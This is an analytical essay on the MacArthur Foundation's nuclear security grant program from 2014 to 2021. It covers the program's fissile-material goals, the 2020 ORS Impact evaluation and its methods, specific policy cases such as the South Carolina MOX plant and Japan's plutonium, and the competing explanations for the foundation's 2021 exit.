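MacArthur hoped that reductions in some countries would make worldwide elimination more likely, since they could strengthen the norm that civilian programs don't need this material. But Japan separated plutonium from used reactor fuel with the stated aim of generating electricity, while the nuclear-armed states kept theirs for weapons. A good argument about the cost of reactor fuel might therefore persuade Japan but not military leaders who want warheads.

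The record before the bet also suggested that elimination was far off. Estimates of the world's highly enriched uranium fell from 1,600 tons in 2009 to 1,370 tons in 2015, although the 2009 figure was uncertain by 300 tons either way. If the stock had in fact fallen that fast and kept falling at the same rate, it would have reached zero around 2050. The estimate for plutonium rose slightly over the same years.

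Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy after MacArthur's exit that experts and policymakers had worked on this problem since the 1960s, and that it could be unrealistic to expect a fundamental change in five or ten years. Kimball's organization worked in the field that was losing the money, but the history supports his view. The dates make more sense as a statement of ambition than as a forecast, and the foundation's rules required the board to measure the program against them.

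### What $100.8 million amounted to

MacArthur made 228 grants from October 2014 to June 2020, totaling $100.8 million, or roughly $17.5 million a year. The grants averaged about $440,000, and most went to groups based in the United States.

Without adjusting for inflation, that was only a little more than the foundation's earlier average of $15 million a year. But the earlier grants had also covered other subjects, so spending on nuclear issues alone rose by more. The total also includes grants from 2014 and 2015 that staff had recommended under the old peace and security program, before the board endorsed the bet. Inside Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that the new program sounded "a bit like it's more of the same work," with a sharper focus, and many grantees had in fact received MacArthur's money for years.

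The nuclear field was so small that this made MacArthur its largest funder in 2016, according to the foundation's own analysis, which also placed it among the top three since 2012. At least 17 funders gave $1 million or more a year between 2015 and 2018. The ranking relies on an index of grants that foundations report themselves, and it omits anonymous donors. Later estimates of MacArthur's share differ.

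### The pivot of September 2017

MacArthur had designed the bet during Obama's presidency, when its staff believed the nuclear regime was stable enough for further progress. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 undermined that belief. His campaign promises made nuclear experts inside and outside government fear that he would damage agreements already under strain.

Emma Belcher, who directed the program, wrote that a year earlier her colleagues had lamented how little the public thought about nuclear weapons. Now people were thinking about them out of fear. Grantees were briefing policymakers, explaining technical questions to journalists and correcting false claims, which left them less time for longer projects. Belcher wanted to give them "surge capacity," or extra resources for responding quickly to threats.

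In September 2017 the board endorsed a change of emphasis, which the foundation called a pivot. Work on protecting the nuclear regime received more money and a larger share of the grants. MacArthur stopped funding work on security between India and Pakistan, but kept its three approaches, five modules and expected outcomes.

The MacArthur Foundation's grants for work on Iran were meant to protect the 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States and other powers, which limited Iran's nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Grantees first tried to counter the Trump administration's argument that the agreement was a bad deal. After the United States withdrew in 2018, they concentrated on keeping European governments committed and looked for ways to give Iran some economic relief. One grantee told the foundation's evaluators that "a slow death" of the agreement was better than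 a quick one.

This was a sensible use of the money, because a government can return to a weakened agreement more easily than it can negotiate a new one. But the work only limited the damage, and meeting the targets still required transformation. The staff assumed that the main treaties could survive until the 2020 election, or until political conditions improved, and that progress could then resume. They did not postpone the 2030 target to allow for the lost years.

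Several grantees told the evaluators they had known little about the strategy or its goals when they received their grants. MacArthur gave them a chance to learn about the strategy's theory of change at meetings in September and October 2019. By then the United States had left both the Iran agreement and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow had given up a whole class of missiles.

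## 2020: The evaluation that found no clear path to the goals

While MacArthur was explaining its theory of change to grantees in the autumn of 2019, its evaluator, ORS Impact, was gathering evidence on whether the theory worked. ORS Impact had evaluated Hewlett's nuclear program and had advised MacArthur's nuclear staff since November 2017. It finished its report on the Big Bet in September 2020, two months before the presidential election that the strategy's dates depended on.

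The MacArthur Foundation published the evaluators' three questions with a summary of the findings. The first was whether progress so far showed a clear path to a more stable nuclear regime by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The second was whether the theory of change was valid and adequate for reaching those goals. The third was whether conditions outside the foundation's control still offered opportunities in the time that remained.

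Line of sight is a demanding test, although the evaluators put no number on the "clear likelihood" of success it required. A program with a 30 percent chance of ending the production of weapons material worldwide would probably fail the test, yet many funders would think $100 million a bargain for that chance. A negative answer means the evidence did not make the goals look likely, but the grants could still have been worth their cost.

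### What the evaluators collected

The evaluators gathered their evidence between May 2019 and June 2020, although some of it covered earlier years. The sample sizes below come from the MacArthur Foundation's *Measurement Approaches* (2021), an annex on methods.

| Evidence | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with grantees | 87, with 77 people | Grantees wanted MacArthur's support to continue |
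| Interviews with congressional fellows | 14 of the 16 contacted | MacArthur paid for the fellowships |
| Interviews with officials | 21 of the 40 identified | Grantees suggested most of the names |
| Interviews with outside experts | 24 of the 41 identified | Some knew little about the grants |
| Survey on long-term goals | 53 of 118 grantees | Low response |
| Focus groups | 4, with about 30 grantees | Talkative members can dominate |
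| Legislators' posts on Twitter | More than 700 accounts, 2016 to 2019 | Public positions only |
| Legislators' votes and co-sponsorships | Six Congresses, from 2009 | No record of speeches or letters |

Grantees and fellows gave 101 of the 146 interviews. The officials could have provided a check on their accounts, but grantees were free not to name anyone if an interview might harm a working relationship. An official who found a grantee's advice useless was therefore unlikely to appear in the sample. All 21 officials were American or European, and the evaluators had trouble reaching people near the top of government, who make many of the decisions the strategy was trying to change.

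The evidence was thinnest on U.S.-Russia relations. Fewer than five grantees worked mainly on that subject, and the evaluators left two out because MacArthur's rules banned contact with organizations based in Russia. For American weapons policy, they relied on a survey that 12 of 35 grantees answered.

The evidence on Congress was more independent of the grantees. A contractor called Protagonist used software to sort legislators' posts by subject, then studied about 6,500 that expressed a view on nuclear issues. Another contractor, Foreign Policy for America, classified bills by whether they were consistent with disarmament, nonproliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and scored each legislator on how often they supported the consistent ones.

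### How they weighed it

When people claimed a success, the evaluators tried to confirm it with someone else. The interview guides that the MacArthur Foundation (2021) released include follow-up questions about when an example of influence occurred and what contributed to it. The team then met to compare themes from different sources, gave more weight to better data, and looked for conclusions all members could accept.

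The evaluators called this approach "constructivist." They expected people with different experience to provide a "mosaic of truths" instead of one correct account. This is a reasonable way to learn how officials and experts understood what had happened, but a much weaker way to establish cause, because the team had no comparison group and no estimate of what governments would have done without the grants. The team also didn't publish a rule for how much each source should count, so another team could have interpreted the same interviews differently.

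MacArthur's staff also had some control over the evidence. They reviewed the interview questions, helped choose the people to interview, and asked the evaluators to leave out certain grantees, for example because a grant was about to end.

These biases mostly favor the program. Grantees had reason to exaggerate their influence, and staff had reason to want a good report. The findings of success therefore need more caution than the finding that MacArthur had no clear path to its goals, which the evaluators reached despite those incentives. Testimony about the political climate is the exception, because grantees who had achieved little could blame the Trump administration.

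### What changed in Congress

The MacArthur Foundation's evaluators found from Twitter data that nuclear issues made up less than 1 percent of legislators' public statements from 2016 to 2019. The number of legislators who discussed these issues regularly rose from 17 to 27, out of 535. Even these members did not say much about the subject, since a legislator could qualify by posting about it in just over four months of an average year and giving it 1.34 percent of their posts.

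Most of the regular speakers took positions that the evaluators considered unsupportive of the nuclear regime. Many of them emphasized maintaining America's strategic position more than treaties or disarmament. Members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee spoke about nuclear issues more than members of the other committees studied, and their statements became less supportive over the four years. MacArthur's strategy assumed that better-informed legislators would also support the regime. The rise from 17 to 27 showed more attention to nuclear issues, but the figures give little sign of greater support.

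Grantees did influence some legislation. One told the evaluators that legislators "lift my language and write it into law." Another counted at least six longstanding goals on weapons systems in the House version of a defense bill. Grantees also helped senators block new sanctions on Iran. Most of this work protected existing policy. Support still divided along party lines, and the evaluators saw no narrowing of that divide since before the Big Bet. Some officials complained that grantees misjudged the congressional calendar and did not understand what drives legislators' decisions.

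The most impressive figure is that senators who had hosted a fellow from the program MacArthur funded at George Washington University introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills in the Congress that began in January 2019. The program's own list, in the Nuclear Security Working Group's *The NSWG Congressional Fellowship*, names nine senators who hosted fellows between 2018 and 2020 and served in that Congress, so about a tenth of the Senate introduced nearly all of its nuclear bills.

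That is far too many to be a coincidence, but the fellows may not be the reason. Offices ask to take part and choose their own fellow from the finalists, so senators who already care about nuclear weapons are more likely to have one. Kristen Mitchell, reporting for the university on a $3.5 million MacArthur grant to expand the program, wrote that the group running it works with members "interested in nuclear security." Angela Schlater, a program officer at MacArthur, wrote that the hosts sat on committees that oversee nuclear issues. Senators on those committees would probably introduce more nuclear bills than their colleagues even without a fellow.

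Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, for example, first introduced a bill in 2016 to stop a president from launching a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war by Congress (Senator Markey's office, *No one person should have unchecked power to end millions of lives*, 2021). The fellowship began in 2017, and Markey's office is listed among the hosts from 2019. He and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced the bill in January 2019 (Representative Lieu's office, *Rep Lieu and Sen Markey Reintroduce Bill to Limit President’s Ability*, 2019). If that bill is among the 13, it doesn't show whether a fellow had any effect.

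There is also evidence that a fellow can help an interested senator do more. Blake Narendra, who had worked in the State Department's arms control bureau, joined Senator Jeff Merkley's office in 2018. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *GWU New Cohort of Congressional Nuclear Security Fellows Announced* (2019), Narendra led work in that first year on two bipartisan resolutions that passed the Foreign Relations Committee, one on nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia and the other on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

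The evaluators acknowledged in a footnote that they could not tell how much fellows had influenced their hosts. They reported that some hosts had become more knowledgeable, but the methods annex says they could not interview any hosts or their staff, so this claim probably came from the fellows themselves. The evaluators could have tested influence better by comparing offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one and did not, since Schlater wrote that far more offices wanted fellows than the program could supply. They could also have compared each host's voting record before and after the fellow arrived, since their voting data went back to 2009.

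### Four decisions about weapons material

The evaluators found their clearest examples of influence in the work on material. They described four cases, as matters stood in mid-2020.

The United States was building a plant in South Carolina to turn surplus weapons plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium for civilian reactors. It had promised Russia in 2000 to dispose of 34 tons of plutonium, and the plant was to handle half. Grantees argued for years that the process created safety and proliferation risks, and that the government could dilute the plutonium or seal it in a stable form instead. The expected cost rose from $1.5 billion to $30 billion over the same period. Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction in 2017, and the project ended the next year.

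Officials confirmed that grantees had shaped the debate. But the project, at twenty times its original price, had many other critics, and the Energy Department agreed to the law that let it end the project. Ending it also left the plutonium in place, with no working way to dispose of it. By 2019 Congress was funding a plan to make plutonium cores for weapons at the same site.

The naval fuel case was more modest but easier to trace to grantees. American submarines run on highly enriched uranium, while France has reactors that use low-enriched uranium. Grantees proposed that Congress fund research as a first step towards changing the American fuel, and congressional staff confirmed their influence. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019, despite resistance from Navy officials. Although the submarines still ran on highly enriched uranium, one grantee called this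 "more progress than anybody could have hoped for" in decades.

Japan had accumulated plutonium for its power reactors, most of which had been out of service since the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Its 1988 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States allowed either country to renegotiate after 30 years. In 2015 a grantee saw that the 2018 date would give American officials a reason to bring up the plutonium, and began briefing them. Grantees also approached officials and journalists in Japan. In July 2018 the Japanese government publicly recognized for the first time that it needed to reduce the stock, although it had not given up its plan to separate more plutonium. Japan's atomic energy commission later adopted some of a grantee's recommendations. Former American officials confirmed the grantee's part in these changes.

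A grantee was working with Finland's nuclear regulator on records for used reactor fuel buried deep underground. Inspectors need to know that nobody has removed the fuel, because it contains plutonium that a country could extract. The grantee was testing blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind many cryptocurrencies, to make the records hard to alter. The evaluators included this pilot project among their four clearest cases, which suggests that they had few to choose from.

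In each case, a government was already considering a decision and a grantee had relevant expertise. This is good evidence that parts of the field could take advantage of such opportunities. None of the four had yet removed a large amount of weapons material, and the evaluators found no link between the grants and changes in the world's stocks. The estimate for highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 to 1,315 tons between 2015 and 2019, mainly because the United States and Russia disposed of surplus. The uncertainty in each figure was more than twice this decrease. The estimate for plutonium rose from 505 to 520 tons.

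### The treaty that stalled

The strategy needed these national decisions to lead towards a worldwide agreement. In 2018 a group of grantees advised the United Nations experts who were preparing for a treaty to end production of fissile material. The experts' report went to the General Assembly, but governments did not begin formal negotiations. Grantees told the evaluators that they lacked the power to resolve the disputes between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

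A smaller attempt had the same result. Grantees encouraged Latin American governments to commit permanently, as a region, to having no highly enriched uranium. Officials were unwilling, partly because some thought their countries might regret it later. These governments had already given up the material, so their reluctance casts doubt on MacArthur's idea that progress in individual countries would build support for a binding agreement. The evaluators also could not see how the gains in the United States or Japan would lead to such an agreement.

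### Gains that look like losses

The evaluators described progress in a worsening climate using terms from Liz Ruedy, who ran evaluation at Democracy Fund, a foundation concerned with American democracy. In the foundation's *Six Models for Understanding Impact* (2018), Ruedy argued that people usually expect a successful program to produce a visible improvement, so they overlook programs that prevent or limit a decline.

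Suppose that the nuclear regime scored 100 on some index in 2016 and would have fallen to 50 by 2020 without any grants. Grants that left it at 60 would have made a palliative gain, grants that held it at 100 a stabilizing one, and grants that raised it to 110 a transformative one. An observer who saw only the fall from 100 to 60 might conclude that the palliative grants had failed, or even done harm, without knowing that the index would otherwise have fallen to 50.

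Nobody can observe that figure directly. Ruedy's follow-up for Democracy Fund, *When the Evidence Isn't Evident* (2019), lists long-term palliative work among the kinds least likely to leave clear evidence, because it is easier to explain why something changed than why it did not get worse. Ruedy still thought funders should look for evidence. A funder that continues its support may be showing patience, or may be refusing to give up on a losing proposition because it has already spent so much.

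Ruedy also described an "opportunistic" model, in which a program does preparatory work that produces little until circumstances change, and then produces results suddenly. The evaluators did not use this label for MacArthur's grants, but it fits the work on Japan better than the labels they did use. It also fits the foundations' work before the Nunn-Lugar Act. A five-year review of such a program may find almost no results if no opportunity has come, even if the preparation was excellent.

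### Where the chain broke

The first steps in MacArthur's strategy mostly worked. Grantees produced credible proposals that officials used, and they kept people talking when governments were not. A representative of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, asked for one of the unofficial dialogues with Russians. American officials sometimes gave grantees questions to pass on in talks with North Koreans and Iranians. One interviewee said private meetings let diplomats speak more openly about the Non-Proliferation Treaty than they could at its formal conferences.

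These results did not produce a stable regime. The unofficial talks did not lead to more productive official ones. Relations with North Korea opened briefly around the 2018 Singapore summit and then closed again. The United States left the Iran agreement and the missile treaty, and in 2020 it decided to leave the Treaty on Open Skies, which let members fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. New START was due to expire in February 2021. The evaluators judged the regime "considerably weaker" than when the Big Bet began.

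Results were mixed on the strategy's four measures of stability. Treaties had eroded, and policymakers described the regime as unstable, but no new country had acquired nuclear weapons, and the number of weapons had not risen significantly. The evaluators could find no connection between the grants and these last two results, so they did not credit the grants with them. They also noted that the United States and Russia were improving their weapons without adding many, so a new arms race might not show up in a count of warheads.

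The evaluators concluded that MacArthur had no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 unless the political climate improved and the foundation changed both its theory and its grants. They saw no clear path to the 2030 agreement either, because it depended on that stability.

The MacArthur Foundation went beyond the evidence when it later wrote that the evaluation had found "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons." The evaluators found useful proposals, open channels and a few national policy decisions, and they described most of the gains for the regime as palliative. Such work may well have made nuclear war less likely, but the evaluators did not measure that likelihood.

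### Politics, data or theory

The evaluators offered several possible reasons for the break: politics may have been too hostile, their data may have been too weak to reveal the grants' effects, or the theory of change may have had gaps. They devoted most of their analysis to the theory because MacArthur could revise it, but they had not shown that it was the main cause.

Weak data can explain only part of the result. Better data might have shown that grantees delayed the collapse of an agreement or persuaded an ally to stay in it, but the United States would still have left three agreements. The weak data therefore makes it hard to say how much credit grantees deserve, but matters much less for judging whether a stable regime was likely by 2025.

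Politics explains more, because the White House made many of the important decisions and the administration distrusted negotiated limits on American power. Grantees had good contacts at the State and Defense departments, but officials who agreed with them were afraid to take a position that the president might reverse the next day. When a decision was open, grantees still had some success during those years, as with the plutonium plant and Japan. This pattern fits capable experts with few opportunities, but it could also mean that they succeeded only on questions that mattered little to the president.

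The theory had problems that a friendlier president would not have solved. It did not explain how research and meetings would change the minds of leaders whom grantees rarely met, or how much stability a worldwide agreement would require. MacArthur funded so many subjects that the evaluators sometimes could not see how the grants were supposed to work together. Grantees seldom planned closely together, partly because they competed for money from the same few funders. The strategy also relied on American influence over countries such as Iran and North Korea, which might not listen to calls for restraint from a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

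Politics seems the best explanation for the damage to treaties between 2017 and 2020, while the gaps in the theory explain why MacArthur had so little to counter it with. The two explanations are hard to separate further, because a theory that works only when leaders already want agreements will look sound or faulty depending on who is president. The long failure to start talks on a production ban suggests that the last part of the theory was weak even when politics were more favorable.

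### Palliative work and transformative goals

The 2017 pivot left the goals for 2025 and 2030 unchanged, although MacArthur now expected that most gains for the regime would be palliative. On the imaginary index, grantees were trying to keep a falling score at 60 instead of 50, while the strategy still required the score to return to a healthy level by 2025 and be high enough for a worldwide agreement soon afterwards. Even if the grants achieved everything staff now wanted, the program could end up further from its goals than when it began.

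The evaluators wrote that success in limiting damage was unlikely to provide a clear path to MacArthur's goals. They advised the foundation to work out when its efforts would shift from limiting damage to creating change, and to decide how much the regime could decline before the foundation needed a different approach.

MacArthur had a chance to settle these questions in 2019. Its leaders received the theory of change and the plan for evaluating it in March, and the board approved both before the evaluators began collecting data in May. By then the United States had been out of the Iran agreement for about a year. The foundation could have set targets that matched the work, such as keeping European governments in that agreement until the next American election, or preserving New START until a new president could extend it. An evaluator could have checked those targets by 2021, and they would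 have been a fairer way to judge grantees than the state of the whole regime.

One argument for keeping the larger goals was that a funder that lowers its targets whenever conditions worsen can always report success, and may keep paying for a slow decline without noticing that it has become intolerable. Fixed goals at least made MacArthur face the gap between its ambitions and its results. But MacArthur learned much more from them about that gap than about whether the grants had been worthwhile, and a funder deciding whether to continue needs to know both.

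The evaluators were more hopeful about future openings than their main finding suggests. They pointed to the uranium and plutonium that the United States had declared surplus, Japan's promises about its own stock, and the need for rules on new types of reactors. They thought grantees could help sustain the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose meetings give outside organizations a formal role. They doubted that a Joe Biden victory in November would be enough to repair relations with Russia or restore the agreements the United States had left. They advised MacArthur to revise its strategy, including by coordinating grantees more closely and considering public campaigns, and described the foundation as well placed to help protect the regime.

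Some of the findings, such as the one about poor coordination, bear on nuclear policy organizations in general because MacArthur's grantees made up a large share of them. But the evaluators did not study what other funders had achieved, and they judged the grants against goals and dates that MacArthur had chosen. They also wrote that the lack of progress might reflect a lack of openings rather than a lack of ability among the organizations. When the foundation published the evaluation, it warned that it had not intended the report to assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general, and that "broader interpretation or application of findings is a misuse of this report."

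## 2021: The decision to leave and the dispute over what it meant

The evaluators advised MacArthur to revise its nuclear strategy. About three months after they finished their report, the foundation decided to stop making nuclear grants. In *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, Kalionzes and Schlater, two of its senior program officers, date the decision to the end of 2020. They say the foundation first worked out how to spend another $30 million on a final round of grants, which it called the capstone.

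Joe Biden had won the presidential election that November, so the foundation was about to get the friendlier president it had assumed in setting its 2025 target. Before Biden took office, the foundation decided to leave the field.

### How the news got out

In February 2021 MacArthur published the evaluation and told grantees by email that the nuclear program would close. Inside Philanthropy reports that staff answered questions on video calls over the following months.

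Other accounts give different dates. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts the announcement in late 2020, which is probably when the decision was made. John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, remembered a much later date, writing in *‘A big blow’* (2021) that MacArthur notified grantees in "late Spring."

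Unclear wording may explain the gap. The MacArthur Foundation later wrote that it had announced in February that it would "shift away from" its strategy and carry out a capstone. A hopeful grantee could have taken that for a change of plan. According to the foundation's summary of its closing evaluation, one lesson staff drew when they looked back on the closure in 2024 was to "avoid ambiguity in communications."

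Most people outside the field learned of the exit in July 2021, when Bryan Bender reported in Politico that Washington's arms control groups were about to lose their biggest backer. MacArthur had published the evaluation five months earlier, in the same month it announced its departure, so readers could easily take the evaluation for the whole explanation. The foundation described it as only "one of several inputs" to the review by its staff and board.

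### Two reasons for leaving

Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge of the program, told Inside Philanthropy that MacArthur was leaving because evidence from grantees, experts and others showed no clear path to the goal, given both the foundation's grants and the opportunities that world events offered. MacArthur had reached this view in a midpoint review, which it held for every Big Bet. Chang did not blame the grantees, and credited them with a "deep and critical impact." She also regretted that the field had not attracted the attention it deserved from other major funders.

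John Palfrey, the foundation's president, argued that programs have to end so that others can begin. He told Inside Philanthropy that without endings, MacArthur could not "change with the times" or fund a more diverse set of grantees. In his 2022 essay on the end of the Big Bets, he acknowledged that nuclear risk persisted but wrote that the foundation would not "resuscitate" strategies it had closed. Palfrey (2023), in *Closing a Chapter, Writing Our New One Together*, wrote that staff and board members would propose ideas for new work, research them, test them with grants, and then formally adopt the best. Local journalism was the first new area he described. He did not rule out a return to nuclear issues, and told Inside Philanthropy that he expected MacArthur to be active in peace and security after 2026, under a different strategy.

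If Chang's reason was decisive, a better evaluation might have kept MacArthur in nuclear policy until at least 2025. Palfrey's argument applies however good the results are, because a foundation with a limited budget has to stop funding some things to start funding others. If his was the main reason, other donors can learn very little about nuclear policy from MacArthur's exit.

Neither reason explains why the foundation did not follow its evaluators' suggestion to try a different nuclear strategy. Joan Rohlfing, president and chief operating officer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), one of MacArthur's largest grantees, said the foundation never explained that choice.

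The time limit on Big Bets does not fully explain the date either. Palfrey described all four programs as approaching their "planned conclusion." But the MacArthur Foundation wrote in a footnote to its 2024 summary that it ended the nuclear program "earlier than originally planned" after the review in late 2020. The foundation would make its last payments at the end of 2023, before the strategy's first big deadline in 2025.

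### What grantees stood to lose

Tierney's center was losing its largest grant, $335,000 a year, which was 28 percent of its budget of about $1.2 million. The MacArthur Foundation's records list 20 grants to the center since 1987, worth $3.5 million, or roughly $100,000 a year. Even allowing for inflation, the center probably depended on MacArthur more in 2021 than it had for most of their relationship.

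The center also had savings, at least by 2023. 990Finder's *Center for Arms Control and*, a summary of the center's tax filings, shows that it spent $1.18 million that year and had net assets of $5.9 million. Unless most of that money arrived after 2021, the center could have covered the lost grant for years. Tierney later told Inside Philanthropy that the center was "very stable" and would adjust, though nobody Tierney knew in the field had expected MacArthur to leave.

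The Arms Control Association, which publishes a monthly journal and advises officials and reporters, had less to fall back on. Its director, Daryl Kimball, wrote in the association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that MacArthur provided $400,000 of the group's $1.6 million annual budget. The association had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time employees. ProPublica's *Arms Control Association*, a database page of the group's tax filings, shows revenue of $1.67 million and spending of $1.46 million in the year to June 2021, so the grant equaled 27 percent of what the group spent.

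Without that $400,000, the association's surplus of $215,000 would have been a deficit of $185,000. Its net assets of $1.5 million could have covered a deficit of that size for about eight years, but donors had reserved much of the money for particular projects. But one year's revenue is an unreliable guide for such a small group. The association's revenue rose from $1.17 million in the year to June 2019 to $1.90 million in the next, an increase much larger than MacArthur's annual grant.

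Both groups received general operating support, which can pay for rent and salaries and is hard to replace with grants for specific projects. So losing a quarter of their budget would probably mean cutting staff unless new donors appeared, but they would not necessarily have to close. Rohlfing cited the foundation's own estimate that MacArthur provided a higher share, around 45 percent, of all philanthropic money for nuclear policy groups. Both figures can be right because MacArthur supported some organizations much more heavily than others, and many also raised money from individuals.

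Grantees objected to the timing as much as to the loss. Rohlfing told Politico that the exit was "a big blow for the field," which needed more money for new ideas. Tierney called the decision "misguided and short-sighted." Krepon pointed out that four nuclear-armed countries in Asia were adding warheads they could use at short notice, and that three of the four main pairs of nuclear rivals had no history of arms control. Mitchel Wallerstein, who had run MacArthur's international grantmaking for five years, called the news a shock and the decision shortsighted in a comment on Krepon's article.

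Rachel Bronson, who led the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more measured. She told Inside Philanthropy that the exit "will prove and is proving disruptive," but she was grateful for three years' notice. MacArthur gave the *Bulletin* and five other organizations larger final grants because it considered them critical to the field.

Most of these critics were losing money, and both Tierney and Kimball were asking readers for donations. Their budget figures are easy to check, but their opinion of the decision is what one would expect from people in their position. Kimball's appeal also misstated the goal, which made an ambitious strategy look absurd. It said MacArthur had aimed to eliminate the world's stocks of weapons-usable material by 2025, when the target for that year was a stable nuclear regime.

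### A failed strategy or a failed field

Kimball wrote that if the board believed it could not reach one goal, it was "puzzling" that the board did not move the money to nuclear work with better prospects. He was assuming that the strategy had failed, rather than the field.

There is a good case that the exit did not reflect a failure by the grantees. The evaluators tested one chain of steps against dates that the foundation had chosen, and a funder can make any group of experts look ineffective by giving them an impossible deadline. Grantees had influenced decisions about plutonium in Japan and South Carolina when officials were open to advice. MacArthur's rules let it end a program because outside events stood in the way, so the exit did not have to be a criticism of anyone's work. The foundation also spent its last $30 million mainly on the field itself, which it is unlikely to have done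 if it considered its grantees incapable. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote that these final grants would put "less focus on discrete policy outcomes" and more on new people and ideas.

This is the right way to read the evaluation, but it does not mean the field was healthy. Some of the weaknesses the evaluators found would have hampered any strategy. Grantees seldom planned together, and some officials thought the grantees misunderstood how Congress worked. Nobody had assessed the rest of the field, so the evaluation is no basis for judging it.

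Kimball also did not name the areas with better prospects. The evaluators had suggested a few, including Japan's plutonium and rules for new types of reactors. A program in those areas might well have succeeded, but it would have been modest, and MacArthur had created the Big Bets to pursue transformative change. That may be why the board did not pick easier goals. With the old peace and security program gone, MacArthur had no obvious place for nuclear work that was useful but unlikely to be transformative.

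### The case for a shake-up

A less flattering explanation is that the field had been stagnating for years and needed a shock. MacArthur and four other large funders had already reached a similar conclusion when they launched N Square. According to N Square, they saw a community that had real achievements but was "small, siloed, and shrinking" and had no reliable way to develop new approaches.

The 2024 closing evaluation supports much of this. The same people had led the field for decades, newcomers found it hard to get established, and organizations had not built public support for their policies. The MacArthur Foundation reports that even some grantees hoped "a shaking up could be just what the field needs," although others expected fewer organizations and less innovation.

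Explaining why MacArthur had left, Rohlfing said nuclear experts had "not done a good job" of making the subject relevant to ordinary people's daily lives. Rohlfing called the departure "a wake-up call" and said the experts had fundamental work to do in making their case to funders and the public. This concession deserves more weight than the same criticism from a departing funder, because Rohlfing led one of the largest organizations in the field and had every reason to defend it.

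If the field had grown stale, though, MacArthur shares the responsibility as its largest funder. It had chosen to fund briefings for officials rather than public campaigns, and organizations that depend on a few foundations tend to do what those foundations will fund. The five funders had also described the field as siloed before the Big Bet began, yet much of the money that followed went to groups MacArthur had supported for years.

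Withdrawing money is also a poor way to renew a field, because the people who leave first may be the ones it most needs. Some grantees told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to go, partly because funding was short. A new analyst on a one-year contract lacks the donors, savings and well-known name of an established organization. Coordination did improve after the W. Alton Jones Foundation's exit in 2001, but not immediately.

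MacArthur did not act as if it wanted a shock, either. It was trying to limit the harm to the groups that a shake-up would have hit. Its first $21.3 million of capstone grants included $9.6 million for organizations it considered critical to the field and $2.7 million for bringing in new voices.

### New leaders and other priorities

Rohlfing attributed the decision more to MacArthur than to the field. A new president had reviewed the foundation's grants and priorities, as new presidents usually do. Public interest in nuclear weapons had faded since the Cold War, and so had the board's knowledge of them. Emma Belcher, who had directed the program, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares. By mid-2020, Rohlfing said, nobody was left at MacArthur to champion nuclear work, and the foundation chose to fund work on climate change and social justice instead. Krepon also blamed new leaders who had "grown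 tired of working in this space," though he thought they preferred to work on homelessness.

On this account, the program had lost its defenders before the evaluators finished writing. A board that already wanted to move on could then treat a negative finding as a reason to leave, whereas a more committed board would have responded by changing course.

MacArthur could have afforded to stay. It had about $8 billion in assets in 2023, and the Big Bet had cost roughly $17.5 million a year, around 0.2 percent of that. The decision must therefore have been about how the foundation wanted to use its money and its staff's attention.

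Palfrey's defenders can answer that he inherited the deadlines from Julia Stasch, who introduced time limits in 2015, four years before he arrived. Inside Philanthropy's *How John Palfrey Is Leading MacArthur Into a New Era of Philanthropy* (2023) concluded that the end dates were "baked into the programs" and that nobody could attribute them to his influence. The other three Big Bets were ending too. Even if one of them, the climate program, had displaced nuclear work, it would itself close in 2026.

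That answer fits the other programs better than this one, because MacArthur closed the nuclear program earlier than it had planned. A time limit also does not stop a foundation from starting a new program on the same subject. MacArthur had replaced an older program with the nuclear Big Bet under Stasch, but it did not follow the Big Bet with another nuclear program under Palfrey.

Palfrey's priorities clearly affected how MacArthur left. Soon after he arrived, he led a process to define the foundation's values, which put diversity, equity and inclusion at the center. One of the four aims of the final nuclear grants was to bring underrepresented groups into the field. Whether those priorities caused the exit is less clear. Rohlfing was not on the board and admitted being unable to speak for MacArthur. The claim that no champions remained may also be overstated, since Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater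 were still there and described the decision as hard.

The most plausible account combines the evaluation with the change of leadership. The evaluation gave the board a reason to stop in 2020 instead of letting the program run its course, but not a reason to abandon nuclear policy altogether. The new leaders' preferences better explain that decision. Chang's and Palfrey's reasons can then both be sincere, with each explaining a different part of what happened.

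### Rare successes and a five-year review

Some donors expect most of their grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. They call this hits-based giving, and it resembles venture capital investing. Applied to nuclear policy, it suggests that MacArthur used the wrong test. The obvious candidates for large successes are the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, the New START treaty of 2010 and the Iran agreement of 2015. Nineteen years passed between the first two, so a review of grants made from late 2014 to 2020 could easily fall in a gap between successes, however good the grantees were.

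MacArthur's own history strengthens the argument. If the foundation had reviewed its first nuclear program after five years, in 1989, it would have found studies on cooperative security at the Brookings Institution but no law. Nobody could have shown how those studies would lead to the Nunn-Lugar Act, because the act dealt with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had not yet happened. The test that MacArthur applied in 2020 would have counted against the work that foundations now cite most often as their great success in this field.

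Krepon objected to the goal. Problems as large as nuclear weapons "resist eradication," he wrote, so funders should expect to manage them and gradually make them smaller. He thought MacArthur had added an unnecessary test by betting on the end of weapons material, then left because the material still existed.

But a funder can use the hits-based argument to excuse any program without results, unless it also checks whether grantees have proposals ready and whether officials return their calls. MacArthur's evaluators checked both and found much to praise, but the foundation gave more weight to the distant goals in its decision.

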